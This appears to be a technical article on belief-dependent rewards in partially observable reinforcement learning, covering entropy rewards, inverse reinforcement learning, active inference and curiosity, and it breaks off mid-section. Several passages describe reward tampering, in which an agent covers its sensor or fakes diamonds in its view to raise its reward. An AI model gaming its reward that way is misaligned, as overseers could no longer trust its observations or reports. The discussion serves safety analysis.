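# Belief-dependent rewards: how to tell whether a trained agent has goals about its own certainty or knowledge

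## Rewards over observations, world states and beliefs

A belief-dependent reward is a reward function whose input is what an agent believes about its surroundings. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that uses reward functions, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The reward function gives each step a number, and the agent learns to act so that the total is as high as possible. Most reward functions score either what the agent's sensors show or the state of the world. A belief-dependent reward can instead score how sure the agent is, for example, and an agent pursuing one may use time or resources to gather information that it has no further use for.

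A designer chooses among these functions in advance. Anyone studying an agent after training has to work out which kind describes its goal. That goal may differ from the reward its developers specified, and the agent's actions may fit more than one goal. If an agent keeps checking a gauge on a machine, its goal might be to get a high reading, to keep the machine in good order, or just to know what state the machine is in.

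### Hidden states and beliefs

The usual model of an agent that cannot see everything is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates it with a robot in a large office building that sometimes overshoots when it moves and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. The model has a set of world states, a set of actions and a set of observations. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. An observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. A reward function r(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

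Suppose a machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty. The agent can test it with a sensor that shows "sound" or "faulty" and is right 80% of the time. It can also repair the machine, which makes it sound, or break it, which makes it faulty. It can cover the sensor with a picture reading "sound", after which the sensor shows "sound" whatever the machine's condition, or it can do nothing. Testing carries a penalty of 0.05, and the other actions carry none. The agent knows all of this but not the machine's initial state.

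Since the agent cannot see the state, it has to act on what it has done and observed so far. Reacting to the latest observation alone works badly, because different situations can look the same. Acting on the most probable state is better but still not enough, since an agent that is lost may do well to stop and read a sign, and for that it must take account of how lost it is. The POMDP solution is to keep a belief b, a probability for every state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

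b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum adjusts the old belief for the effects of the action. The observation function then weights each state by how likely the agent's observation was in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. For the machine, one "sound" reading moves the probability of "sound" from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second moves it to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. A "sound" and a "faulty" reading cancel out. Once the agent has covered the sensor, a "sound" reading is certain in either state, so the belief doesn't change.

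An agent can also learn from not seeing a goal. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four squares, with a recognizable goal in the third. An agent starts out equally likely to be in any of the other squares, and its moves go the wrong way 10% of the time. If it moves east and does not see the goal, it assigns the four squares probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, it assigns the last square a probability of 0.736.

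A correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, which means that nothing else in the record of past actions and observations would help the agent predict what comes next or earn more. One can therefore treat the belief itself as the state of a new decision problem, the belief MDP, in which the agent sees its "state" perfectly. The value of a belief, meaning the most reward the agent can expect from there on, obeys

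V(b) = max over a of [ ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

where ρ(b, a) is the reward for taking action a while holding belief b. In an ordinary POMDP that reward is simply an average of the rewards on states:

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) r(s, a)

If the reward is 1 for a sound machine and 0 for a faulty one, an agent that assigns probability 0.8 to "sound" expects a reward of 0.8. So even an ordinary agent plans with its beliefs, and it will give up some reward to run a test if the result might change what it does next. But it gets no reward for the result itself. As Cooper and Velasquez (2026) say in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, information gathering has no intrinsic value in a standard POMDP. The model also has no special class of information-gathering actions. Every action can both change the world and reveal something about it, and the planner weighs the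 two effects together.

### What each kind of reward pays for

An observation reward depends on what the agent's sensors show now. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent in a small grid that earns reward for each diamond it currently sees in a goal area. The agent can increase its reward by adding fake diamonds to its own view, which works the same way as the picture over the machine's sensor.

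A world-state reward depends on how the world is, whether or not the agent can see it. A belief reward, written ρ(b), depends on the agent's probabilities. The machine needs one agent of each kind:

- The observation agent earns 1 at each step when the sensor shows "sound".
- The world-state agent earns 1 at each step when the machine is sound.
- The belief agent earns 1 − H(b) at each step, where H(b) is the entropy of its belief in bits. Entropy measures uncertainty. With two states it is 1 at fifty-fifty and 0 when the agent is certain, so this agent's pay runs from 0 to 1 as it becomes sure, and it does not matter what it becomes sure of.

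All three pay 0.05 for a test. Before that cost, a few situations pay them as follows.

| Situation | Belief in "sound" | Observation agent | World-state agent | Belief agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty machine, one test, which shows "sound" | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Sound machine, one test, which shows "faulty" | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Faulty machine, sensor covered before any test | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
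| Agent has broken the machine, and a test shows "faulty" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sound machine, three tests, all showing "sound" | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |

The averaging formula turns every world-state reward into a function of the belief, but that function is always linear, so with two states its graph is a straight line. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) states that ordinary POMDP rewards must be linear in the belief, while a belief reward may be any function of it. A reward for certainty has to be nonlinear. To give 1 to an agent that is sure the machine is sound and 1 to an agent that is sure it is faulty, a world-state reward would have to assign 1 to both states, and an agent with no idea which is true would then also receive 1. The name "belief reward" is therefore most useful for functions like 1 − H(b),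 which no assignment of rewards to states and actions can match.

Rewards over histories also blur the boundaries. An agent computes its belief from its past actions and observations, and a reward function over the whole history can include the same calculation. Suppose the agent has only tested the machine, and "sound" readings outnumber "faulty" ones by n. Its belief in "sound" is then 4ⁿ/(4ⁿ + 1). A rule that computes this fraction by counting readings and gives a reward of 1 − H of that fraction matches the belief agent's reward exactly without mentioning beliefs. Everitt and colleagues point out more generally that a belief cannot contain more information than the history it summarizes, so a reward over histories can capture any task that a belief reward can. Such a reward can even be given for following one exact policy and nothing else. Here, "observation reward" means a reward on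 the current observation, because including rewards over histories would erase the distinction between wanting a reading and wanting to know. The older literature does not always draw this line. Everitt and colleagues note that in 2011 Daniel Dewey used "observation-utility maximization" for optimizing rewards over whole histories.

### Origins in planning and in AI safety

Belief rewards entered the planning literature as a way to express something POMDPs could not. In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010) studied active sensing, where the whole task is to find something out. In one of their examples, the agent must come to know where a hidden object is. It can succeed without ever seeing the object, by searching every location but one. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot capture this success, because the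 object never moved and only the agent's knowledge changed. Including the entire history in the state would solve this, but the number of states would grow enormously. Araya-López and colleagues instead kept the rest of the POMDP and let the designer specify a reward ρ(b, a) on the belief and action directly, which they called a ρ-POMDP. The reward 1 − H(b) in the machine example is their entropy reward for two states.

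They also raised the objection that information is always a means, so a properly specified problem should reward whatever the information is for. They replied that in surveillance, or in exploring an unknown area, the designer may not know what will turn up or how to react to it, and so separates finding information from using it. This is a good reason for a designer to reward information, but it doesn't show whether a trained agent treats information as a means or an end, which is what the analyst wants to know.

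*Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi et al., 2025) cites active localization as an application of the framework. The robot's aim there is to determine its own position rather than to reach a particular place. Molloy's list of applications includes covert and privacy-preserving control, where the designer wants uncertainty to increase. Many such problems combine a reward for states and actions with a reward for beliefs. Cooper and Velasquez write the objective as a sum of R(s, a) and ρ(b). The belief agent above has the same form, since the reward it loses by running a test depends on its action and the rest of its reward depends on its belief.

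In AI safety, the idea came from a worry that agents rewarded for their observations might fool their own sensors. To avoid this, Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed that an agent compute its utility from its learned model of the world instead of from its observations. Hibbard gave the example of an owner whose dogs are out of sight and silent, probably resting in the kitchen. The owner cares about how the dogs are, and judges that from a mental model instead of from anything currently in view.

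Everitt and colleagues present this proposal under the heading of belief-based rewards, which makes it easy to confuse with the ρ-POMDP. Hibbard's formula averages utility over the possible hidden histories of the world, weighting each history by its probability given what the agent has done and seen. This is the same kind of average as in an ordinary POMDP. The agent's utility depends on how the dogs are, and it uses its beliefs to estimate that, so it has a world-state reward and gets no reward for being certain.

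### Inferring a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of determining the reward function an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behavior and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. This is Stuart Russell's original statement of the problem from 1998, as quoted by Choi and Kim (2011) in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*. Many reward functions usually fit the same behavior. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every action equally good, and the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the problem ill-posed. Bayesian inverse planning deals with this by assigning a prior probability to each of several candidate goals, calculating how likely a planner with each goal would have been to take the observed actions, and updating the probabilities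 by Bayes' rule. *AutoToM* (2025) traces the method to work by Baker and colleagues in 2009 on how people infer one another's beliefs and goals.

Choi and Kim's extension of IRL to POMDPs and *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) can both handle agents with beliefs, but they leave out goals about beliefs. Choi and Kim search for a reward R(s, a) on states and actions. The 2025 paper gives the agent a belief that changes over time, but the agent's goal g enters through R(s, a, g), which is also a reward on states and actions.

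The machine example shows why this omission matters. Suppose the machine is behind glass, so the agent can only test it or do nothing. On each machine, the agent tests until one kind of reading leads the other by three, then stops, whichever kind is ahead. The belief agent behaves this way because it stops when another test would add too little certainty to be worth 0.05. The lead at which it stops depends on how much it discounts the future.

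Neither a world-state reward nor an observation reward explains the pattern. Under either one, the expected advantage of one more test over doing nothing is a straight-line function of the belief, because the machine's condition fixes what the test earns on average. The agent stops testing at beliefs of about 0.02 and 0.98, so the advantage must be zero or less at both. A straight line that is not above zero at either end is not above zero anywhere between them, so none of the tests was worth taking. The only exception is a reward that makes testing and doing nothing exactly equal, but that reward would fit any other behavior just as well.

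An analyst who considers only world-state and observation rewards will still get an answer, possibly a confident one. Suppose the agent tests five times and then does nothing for seven steps. The world-state agent should never test, since a test behind the glass cannot improve anything. The observation agent should test at every step, because the chance of a "sound" reading never falls below 20% and the penalty for testing is only 0.05. If each candidate takes its preferred action 90% of the time, the record has a probability of about 4.8 in a million under the world-state reward and 0.06 in a million under the observation reward. With equal priors, the analyst ends up 99% sure that the agent cares about the machine's condition and expects it to make repairs once the glass is gone. Yet choosing by coin flip at each step would produce the same record with a probability of about 244 in a million,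 some fifty times higher than under the world-state reward.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied this failure in robots that learn from people. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's list of things a person might care about doesn't include distance from the table. Standard methods choose the best hypothesis on the list without checking whether any of them is right. In their method, the robot infers both the person's goal and how closely the person's behavior follows it. If the fit is poor for every goal on the list, the robot should conclude that the list is incomplete. Applied to the machine, this check would catch the mistake but would not reveal that the missing goal was certainty.

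Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the check can also miss a goal that isn't on the list. Some listed goal may explain the resulting behavior fairly well, and the remaining mismatch then looks like noise. They expect this to happen more often as the list grows more expressive, and the only remedy they offer is a larger and more varied record of behavior.

Goals are even harder to establish for agents built on language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that there is no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems. They note that behavioral experiments can identify a goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent sees everything and maximizes its utility perfectly. They also trained probes, small decoders that read a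 network's internal activity, on a language model navigating a grid, and recovered a rough map of where the model took itself and its goal to be. They made the grid fully visible, partly so that the model would have no hidden state to form beliefs about.

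## Writing down a reward for certainty about a hidden state

The reward 1 − H(b) is one of several formulas for the goal of being certain, and they do not all produce the same behavior. Someone who suspects an agent of having such a goal has to pick a formula before predicting what the agent would do. The machine from the previous section, whose test is right 80% of the time, illustrates most of the differences.

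### Candidate formulas

Araya-López and colleagues use negative entropy, shifted so that complete ignorance earns zero:

ρ(b) = log₂|S| + Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

Here |S| is the number of states, so for the machine this reward equals the belief agent's, 1 − H(b). One test, whatever its result, lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.722 and raises the reward from 0 to 0.278.

A simpler choice is the probability of the most likely state, which one test raises from 0.5 to 0.8. Araya-López and colleagues also suggest the distance between the belief and the uniform belief, which treats all states as equally likely. If we measure this distance by adding up the absolute differences in probability, one test raises it from 0 to 0.6. With two states, the distance is always twice the top probability minus one, so the two rewards are the same measure on different scales. With three states, they can rank beliefs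 differently. The beliefs (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) have the same top probability, but the second rules out a state, is twice as far from uniform, and has an entropy of 1 bit instead of 1.5.

The designer may also care what the agent becomes sure of. Cooper and Velasquez list divergence from a target belief among the common choices. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move further apart. If the target is certainty that the machine is sound, the reward for closeness to it is log₂ b(sound).

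Finally, a reward can mix certainty with ordinary goals. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues, 2016) subtracts a weighted measure of uncertainty from the expected reward on states and actions. The last row of the table shows such a reward for an agent that earns 1 for a sound machine and gives certainty a weight of 1.

| Reward | Before the test | After "sound" | After "faulty" | Average after the test |
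|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-state reward, b(sound) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Negative entropy, 1 − H(b) | 0 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Probability of the likeliest state | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Distance from the uniform belief | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Closeness to certainty of "sound", log₂ b(sound) | −1 | −0.32 | −2.32 | −1.32 |
| World-state reward plus negative entropy | 0.5 | 1.078 | 0.478 | 0.778 |

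All of these score the belief the agent holds. Information gain scores the change instead. In several of their test problems, Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, reward the drop in entropy from one belief to the next, H(b) − H(b′). Over a long run this makes less difference than one might expect, because most of the terms cancel:

Σₜ γᵗ [H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁)] = H(b₀) − (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ H(bₜ₊₁)

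Because the starting entropy H(b₀) is fixed, an agent rewarded for gaining information ranks its options exactly as an agent rewarded for having information would if its weight on certainty were multiplied by 1 − γ. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that earns negative entropy at every step will sacrifice up to 20 times as much other reward for the same lasting certainty as an agent rewarded for gaining information.

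The equivalence between negative entropy and information gain no longer holds if the gain is measured from a different starting belief. Lauri and colleagues measure it from the belief the agent predicts after its action has changed the world but before the sensor reading arrives. The gain then doesn't penalize uncertainty created by the agent's own action. In their example, a robot loses m bits of information about its position if it moves fast and fewer if it moves slowly, and the sensor then recovers k bits in either case. Negative entropy favors moving slowly. Lauri and colleagues conclude that information gain favors moving fast, but by their definition the gain is k bits either way, so the robot should be indifferent.

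### Why the shape of the reward decides whether an agent looks

An agent that follows Bayes' rule cannot expect a test to push its belief in a particular direction. At fifty-fifty, the machine's test leads to a belief of 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, and these average to 0.5. At 0.8, the agent expects a "sound" reading with probability 0.68, which would take it to 0.941, and a "faulty" reading with probability 0.32, which would take it back to 0.5. The average is 0.8 again. (If an action also changes the world, the later beliefs average to the one the agent predicts from the action alone.)

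So a test spreads the belief out around its present value, and the agent's gain from this depends on the curvature of its reward. If the reward is a straight line, the good and bad results cancel, as in the first row of the table. If it is convex (curves upward), the average reward after the test is higher than the reward before it, so the agent has a motive to test even if it can't use the result. If it is concave (curves downward), the average is lower, and the agent does better not to test.

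The closeness reward in the table is concave. It rewards an agent for being sure that the machine is sound, but a test lowers the agent's expected reward from −1 to −1.32. The agent should repair the machine without testing it, because the repair makes it certain at once that the machine is sound. Closeness to any other target is also concave if closeness means minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence or minus an ordinary distance, because these measures are convex and the negative of a convex function is concave. With some targets, the reward is linear. For example, the distance from certainty of "sound", measured by absolute differences, is 2 − 2b(sound), so a reward for making it small is equivalent to a world-state reward for a sound machine.

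Rewards on the current observation are linear in the belief, as world-state rewards are. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) shows this by averaging the reward for each reading over the states that could produce it, which leaves an ordinary reward on states and actions. If the agent tests the machine and earns 1 for a "sound" reading, its expected reward is 0.2 + 0.6 b(sound). Thomas and colleagues call the conversion trivial. Belief rewards therefore differ from the other two kinds by being curved in the belief.

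An analyst sees the agent's choices, which depend on the value function as well as the reward. Even with an ordinary reward, the value of a belief is usually curved. Each plan's expected value is linear in the belief, the agent picks the best plan for its belief, and the maximum of several linear functions is convex. This curvature gives information instrumental value, so an agent with an ordinary reward also has a reason to gather it. Adding an action that lets the agent guess the state can even reproduce some curved rewards exactly.

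The shape of the reward curve also matters. After one "sound" reading, a second test lowers the expected entropy by another 0.18 bits, so an agent rewarded for negative entropy still has a reason to run it. An agent rewarded for its top probability expects no gain from the second test, because its expected top probability stays at 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8. Its reward has a kink at fifty-fifty and is straight on either side, so only tests that could change which state it favors can raise its expected reward. Two more tests could do that, and the majority of three readings is right 89.6% of the time. This agent may therefore stop after one test if it plans one step ahead and continue if it plans two.

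Thomas and colleagues also consider a reward that is neither convex nor concave. A guard has to locate a museum visitor and earns 1 whenever the highest probability it assigns to any location is above 0.8, and nothing otherwise. In the machine example, the first test would earn nothing under this reward because it takes the belief only to 0.8. A second matching reading earns the reward, but a third test would carry a 24% risk of losing it, so the agent tests while it is unsure and then stops.

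Reversing the sign of a certainty reward gives an agent that tries to stay uncertain. Molloy tested both versions on a three-by-three grid whose edges wrap around. The agent started with no idea where it was, its moves failed 20% of the time, and after each one it saw only whether its square was black or white. The first agent earned a weighted distance between the uniform belief and its belief about which column it was in, and the second lost that amount. Over 100 steps, the first agent's best guess of its column was right 98.8 times on average and the second's 37.2 times, close to the one in three expected from guessing. An agent moving at random was right 83.8 times. The second agent could not turn off its sensor, so it could stay uncertain only through its choice of moves.

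An agent may also have to choose between becoming more certain and becoming less certain. In Thomas and colleagues' LostOrFound problem, an agent in a circular corridor can declare itself "found" and earn more the less uncertain it is about its position, or declare itself "lost" and earn three times the entropy of its belief about its position. The agent does best by declaring itself lost and wandering. A planner that looked one step ahead scored about 31, and one that looked three steps ahead scored about 62.

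### Planning for a belief reward

To predict what an agent with one of these rewards would do, the analyst has to solve its planning problem, which is easier if the reward ρ is convex. Araya-López and colleagues proved that if ρ is convex and planning starts from a convex estimate of the value, the value function is convex at every step. This holds because adding functions, averaging them over observations and taking the maximum over actions all preserve convexity.

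Standard POMDP algorithms store the value function as a set of flat pieces and use whichever is highest at each belief. They can handle a curved reward if it is first replaced by flat pieces that touch it at chosen points. For the machine, the line that touches 1 − H(b) at 0.8 has a slope of 2. At certainty, this line gives 0.678 instead of 1, so a planner using only this line would undervalue moving from 0.8 to certainty. Adding points near 0 and 1 reduces the error. Araya-López and colleagues bound the error in the reward by Cδ^α, where δ is the largest distance from any belief to the nearest chosen point, and C and α depend on how sharply the reward can change. With exact updates, the error in the value function is then at most Cδ^α/(1 − γ). The bound applies to negative entropy even though its slope becomes infinite at certainty.

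Concave rewards need an approach that doesn't assume convexity. Molloy's theorem requires only a limit on how fast the reward can change as the belief changes. The value function then has such a limit too, for any discount factor below 1. Earlier results for belief rewards needed a discount factor below 0.5, so they could not cover Molloy's grid agents, which used 0.95. A planner can use the value function's limit to put upper and lower bounds on the value of beliefs it has not yet examined. There is still no proof that these bounds remain valid as the planner refines them.

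Larger problems need sampling. ρPOMCPOW, the planner of Benchetrit and colleagues, builds a tree of possible futures from the agent's current belief. Each simulation draws one possible state, follows it through a series of actions and observations, and adds it as a sample to every belief it passes. Benchetrit and colleagues prove that the beliefs in the tree become more accurate as planning goes on, but they leave open whether the planner's choices converge on the best ones. The slowest part is computing the reward, because estimating the entropy of a sampled belief takes time that grows with the square of the number of samples. ρPOMCPOW therefore updates the previous estimate instead of starting over. On a localization task where the only positive reward was information gain, it scored 29.0 with a tenth of a second to plan each move and 45.9 with a full second. With the same increase in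 planning time, a planner that keeps a fixed number of samples per belief went from 36.7 to 38.7.

*No Compromise in Solution Quality* (Zhitnikov, Sztyglic and Indelman, 2023) saves time in another way. Its planners calculate upper and lower bounds on the entropy that are quick to compute, and tighten them only when they are too loose to show which action is better. The planners choose the same action as the slower ones they replace.

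Benchetrit and colleagues also tried adding information gain to the reward to help an agent plan how to reach a goal. The agent could find its position only near beacons. With one second of planning per move, ρPOMCPOW scored 26.2 with information gain, while a similar planner without information gain scored 18.5. So designers may give an agent a belief reward only to help it achieve another goal.

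### Deriving the weight on information

When a reward combines certainty with other goals, someone has to set the weight. Cooper and Velasquez argue that active inference already fixes it. Active inference is a theory, used in neuroscience and machine learning, that treats both perception and action as approximate Bayesian inference. Its agents choose actions to minimize a quantity called expected free energy:

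G = −E[ln P(o)] − E[information gain]

G is low when the agent expects observations it prefers, which have high P(o), and when it expects to learn about the hidden state. Both terms are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

Cooper and Velasquez begin with tasks in which an agent makes as many observations as it wants and then commits to a final action. They replace ln P(o) with the task reward and prove that, without discounting and over a finite number of steps, minimizing expected free energy gives the same policy as maximizing task reward plus information gain with a weight of exactly 1. The proof is mostly a sign change. Another proposition extends the result to tasks where the agent also moves around, as long as neither moving nor observing changes the hidden state, as a biopsy would but a medical scan would not.

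Wei had already written expected free energy as a reward on beliefs and noticed that the expected gain from a test is greatest when the agent is unsure and zero when it is certain. For the machine, the gain is 0.278 bits at a belief of 0.5 and 0.182 bits at 0.8. This makes the reward concave in the belief the agent holds before the test. The reward still gives the agent an incentive to look, but the convexity theorem no longer applies directly. Without discounting, the cancellation used earlier reduces the sum of the gains to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, so one can replace them with a single convex reward on the final belief.

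Cooper and Velasquez compared planners that used a weight of 1 with planners that used a larger weight, and with planners that looked equally far ahead but valued only the task reward. In Tiger, the agent listens at two doors and chooses one, earning 10 if it is right and losing 100 if it is wrong. In Diagnosis, it picks one of four conditions after running tests, and in Bandit, one of four payoffs after inspecting them. In RockSample, it moves around a grid and collects rocks that may be good or bad. In Inspection, it checks 16 components for faults, which makes 65,536 possible states. The testbed has two states and a sensor that is right 75% of the time. Each use of the sensor subtracts 0.1 from the reward, a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer loses 1.

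| Task | Task reward only | Weight 1 | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 5.15 | 5.23 | 5.19 (weight 20) |
| Diagnosis | −2.37 | −1.50 | −3.63 (weight 100) |
| Bandit | 5.65 | 6.27 | 3.78 (weight 100) |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 11.75 | 19.57 | 20.82 (weight 5) |
| Inspection, 16 components | −46.09 | −45.71 | −43.51 (weight 5) |
| Testbed | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.40 (weight 50) |

The scores count task reward only. A planner that looked far enough ahead would earn the most task reward without any bonus, so where the bonus helps, it makes up for a short planning horizon. The clearest case is a search for a target hidden in one of 64 squares. Looking two steps ahead, the planner without a bonus assigned little value to a scan that would barely narrow the search, and it found the target in 2.5% of episodes. With a bonus weight of 1, it found the target in 66.5%.

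On the testbed, the bonus made the agent do worse at the task. With a bonus weight of 1, the agent made 5.55 observations on average, against 3.22 without the bonus. Its accuracy rose from 90.5% to 97.1%, but the penalties for the extra observations outweighed the reward gained from higher accuracy. An agent that values certainty for its own sake should behave this way.

Cooper and Velasquez explain the difference with a formula for the smallest weight at which an agent planning one step ahead would observe. They report a threshold of 0.60 for the testbed and negative thresholds for the other tasks they list. But their formula gives a negative threshold for the testbed too, about −3.06. A negative threshold is also weak evidence for a weight of 1, since it means the agent would observe with no bonus. Their simulation of 100 random two-state tasks is more informative. A weight of 1 came close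 to the best possible weight in 9% of the tasks when the agent planned one step ahead, and in 32% when it planned three.

### Changing the units of reward

Multiplying every task reward and cost by the same positive number k tests whether the weight is fixed. An ordinary agent would behave the same, because its options keep their order. The agent with the information bonus now maximizes kR + I, where R is the original task reward and I is the information gain. That is the same as maximizing R + I/k. If the designer switches from dollars to cents, k is 100, and the supposedly fixed weight of 1 acts like a weight of 0.01.

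Cooper and Velasquez found that weights between 0.5 and 2 gave nearly the same task reward everywhere, so doubling or halving the units would not matter. When they ran the testbed with a weight of 20, however, the score fell from 0.39 to −0.16. Dividing all the testbed's rewards and penalties by 20 and keeping the weight at 1 would produce exactly the same behavior as that weight of 20.

The units also explain why the bonus made no difference on Tiger. With two states, the expected information gain over a whole episode cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so at a weight of 1 the bonus is worth at most 0.69 points. A wrong choice on Tiger scores 110 points less than a right one. On the testbed the difference is only 2 points, so the bonus is large enough to affect when the agent stops.

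The derivation fixes the weight only after someone has decided how strong a preference one point of reward represents. Wei's version makes this decision explicit by setting the preferred probability of an observation proportional to the exponential of its reward. One extra point makes an observation about 2.7 times as probable under the agent's preferences, and multiplying the rewards by 10 raises that factor to about 22,000. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) shows that active inference maximizes reward when the agent prefers only the trajectories with the highest reward. Multiplying the rewards by ever larger numbers approaches the same limit, where the information bonus has no influence. Cooper and Velasquez use raw task rewards to avoid having to calibrate preferences, but the choice of reward units still determines how strong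 those preferences are.

An analyst therefore has to infer the weight on certainty from how much of something else the agent gives up to become more certain. For example, the agent that tests the machine until one kind of reading leads by three runs its last test at a lead of two, accepting a penalty of 0.05 for an expected entropy reduction of 0.065 bits. It declines the next test, which has the same penalty but an expected reduction of only 0.018 bits. If the agent plans one step ahead and earns each reduction in entropy once, it values a bit at between 0.77 and 2.8 points of reward.

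## Writing down a reward for learning how the environment works

The agent that tests the machine knows that its sensor is right 80% of the time, so its belief concerns only the machine's current condition. If another agent had to find out how reliable the sensor is, its belief would also cover the rules of the environment, meaning the probabilities that actions lead to particular states and that states lead to particular observations. Rewards for learning these rules are called "curiosity" or "intrinsic motivation". Designers use them to make an agent explore when ordinary rewards are rare.

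The formulas for certainty rewards also apply to learning the environment's rules if we treat those rules as a part of the hidden state that never changes. But because no action can change the rules, the agent can't become certain about them through a shortcut like repairing the machine, and has to gather evidence.

### Surprise, information gain and learning progress

Suppose the agent has a list of hypotheses about its environment and assigns each hypothesis ν a probability w(ν). Its prediction for the next observation e is the weighted average of what the hypotheses predict:

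ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

Researchers have used "curiosity" for three quantities. The surprise of an observation is −log₂ ξ(e), a form of prediction error that is large when the agent thought the observation improbable. Information gain is again a fall in entropy, this time the entropy of w. Learning progress is the improvement in the agent's predictions, measured here as the expected fall in surprise from one observation to the next.

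The noisy television, a screen that shows one coin flip at each step, is the standard case for comparing surprise and information gain. If the agent knows that the coin is fair, every flip carries −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit of surprise. After a thousand flips the surprise adds up to 1,000 bits, but the agent knows no more about the screen than it did at the start. Its information gain is zero at every step because it has no other hypothesis to rule out.

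Now suppose the agent thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 80% of the time, so it predicts heads with probability 0.65. Heads carries 0.62 bits of surprise and lowers the agent's probability that the coin is fair to 0.38, while tails carries 1.51 bits and raises it to 0.71. On average, the flip reduces the entropy of w by 0.073 bits. The agent started with 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin, so it cannot expect to gain more than 1 bit, however many flips it watches.

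| What the agent believes about the coin | Expected surprise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) | Expected learning progress (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair or 80% heads, equally likely | 0.934 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| Always heads or always tails, equally likely | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Certainly always heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one agent is sure a coin is fair, and another thinks it always lands the same way but doesn't know which. Both predict heads with probability 0.5, so they expect the same surprise from the next flip. But the first agent has nothing to learn about the coin, while the second will learn from one flip which way it always lands. Any formula that uses only the prediction and the result gives both agents the same value, so information gain has to be a function of the belief w itself.

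Computing surprise requires only a predictor, which can be a network that outputs one guess without keeping a list of hypotheses. If the predictions do come from a belief, the expected surprise is a function of that belief and the agent's next action, ρ(b, a). But it rises with any uncertainty about the next observation, including uncertainty that learning can't remove. Surprise isn't an observation reward either, since the same "heads" gives one agent 1 bit of surprise and another 0.62 bits.

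Learning progress also requires only a predictor, plus a record of its earlier errors. Like information gain, it gives no reward for flipping a coin known to be fair. When the coin may be biased, it gives much less reward than information gain does, because knowing slightly more about the bias hardly improves the next prediction. The two also differ when the learner is poor. A network that cannot learn some pattern makes no progress on it, even if the observations contain plenty of information about it. A network that forgets one room while learning another can be rewarded a second time for learning the first.

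Surprise and information gain are related by a simple identity, where H is entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

H(ξ) = Σ w(ν) KL(ν ‖ ξ) + Σ w(ν) H(ν)

The left side is the expected surprise. The first sum on the right is the expected information gain, and the second is the noise that would remain if the agent knew the true hypothesis. For the possibly biased coin, 0.934 = 0.073 + 0.861, where 0.861 is the average of 1 bit for a fair coin and 0.722 bits for the biased one. As the agent learns, the information gain shrinks to zero but the noise remains.

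A single observation can also leave the agent less certain. If the first flip is tails and the second is heads, the probability of a fair coin falls from 0.71 to 0.61, and the entropy rises by 0.10 bits. Some methods avoid this negative reward by using the divergence of the new belief from the old one instead. The divergence is never negative, and here it is 0.04 bits. The two measures have the same average over the possible observations, so an agent that maximizes expected reward ranks its options the same way under either.

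### Knowledge-seeking agents

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world. The agent is based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI takes every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can describe. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Unlike Orseau's agent, AIXI needs someone to define that reward.

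There are two main versions of the idea. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the value of a policy π under each, counting everything the agent will observe from now until some final step m:

V_Ent(π) = E[ −log₂ ξ(eₜ … eₘ) ]

V_IG(π) = Σ w(ν) KL(ν^π ‖ ξ^π)

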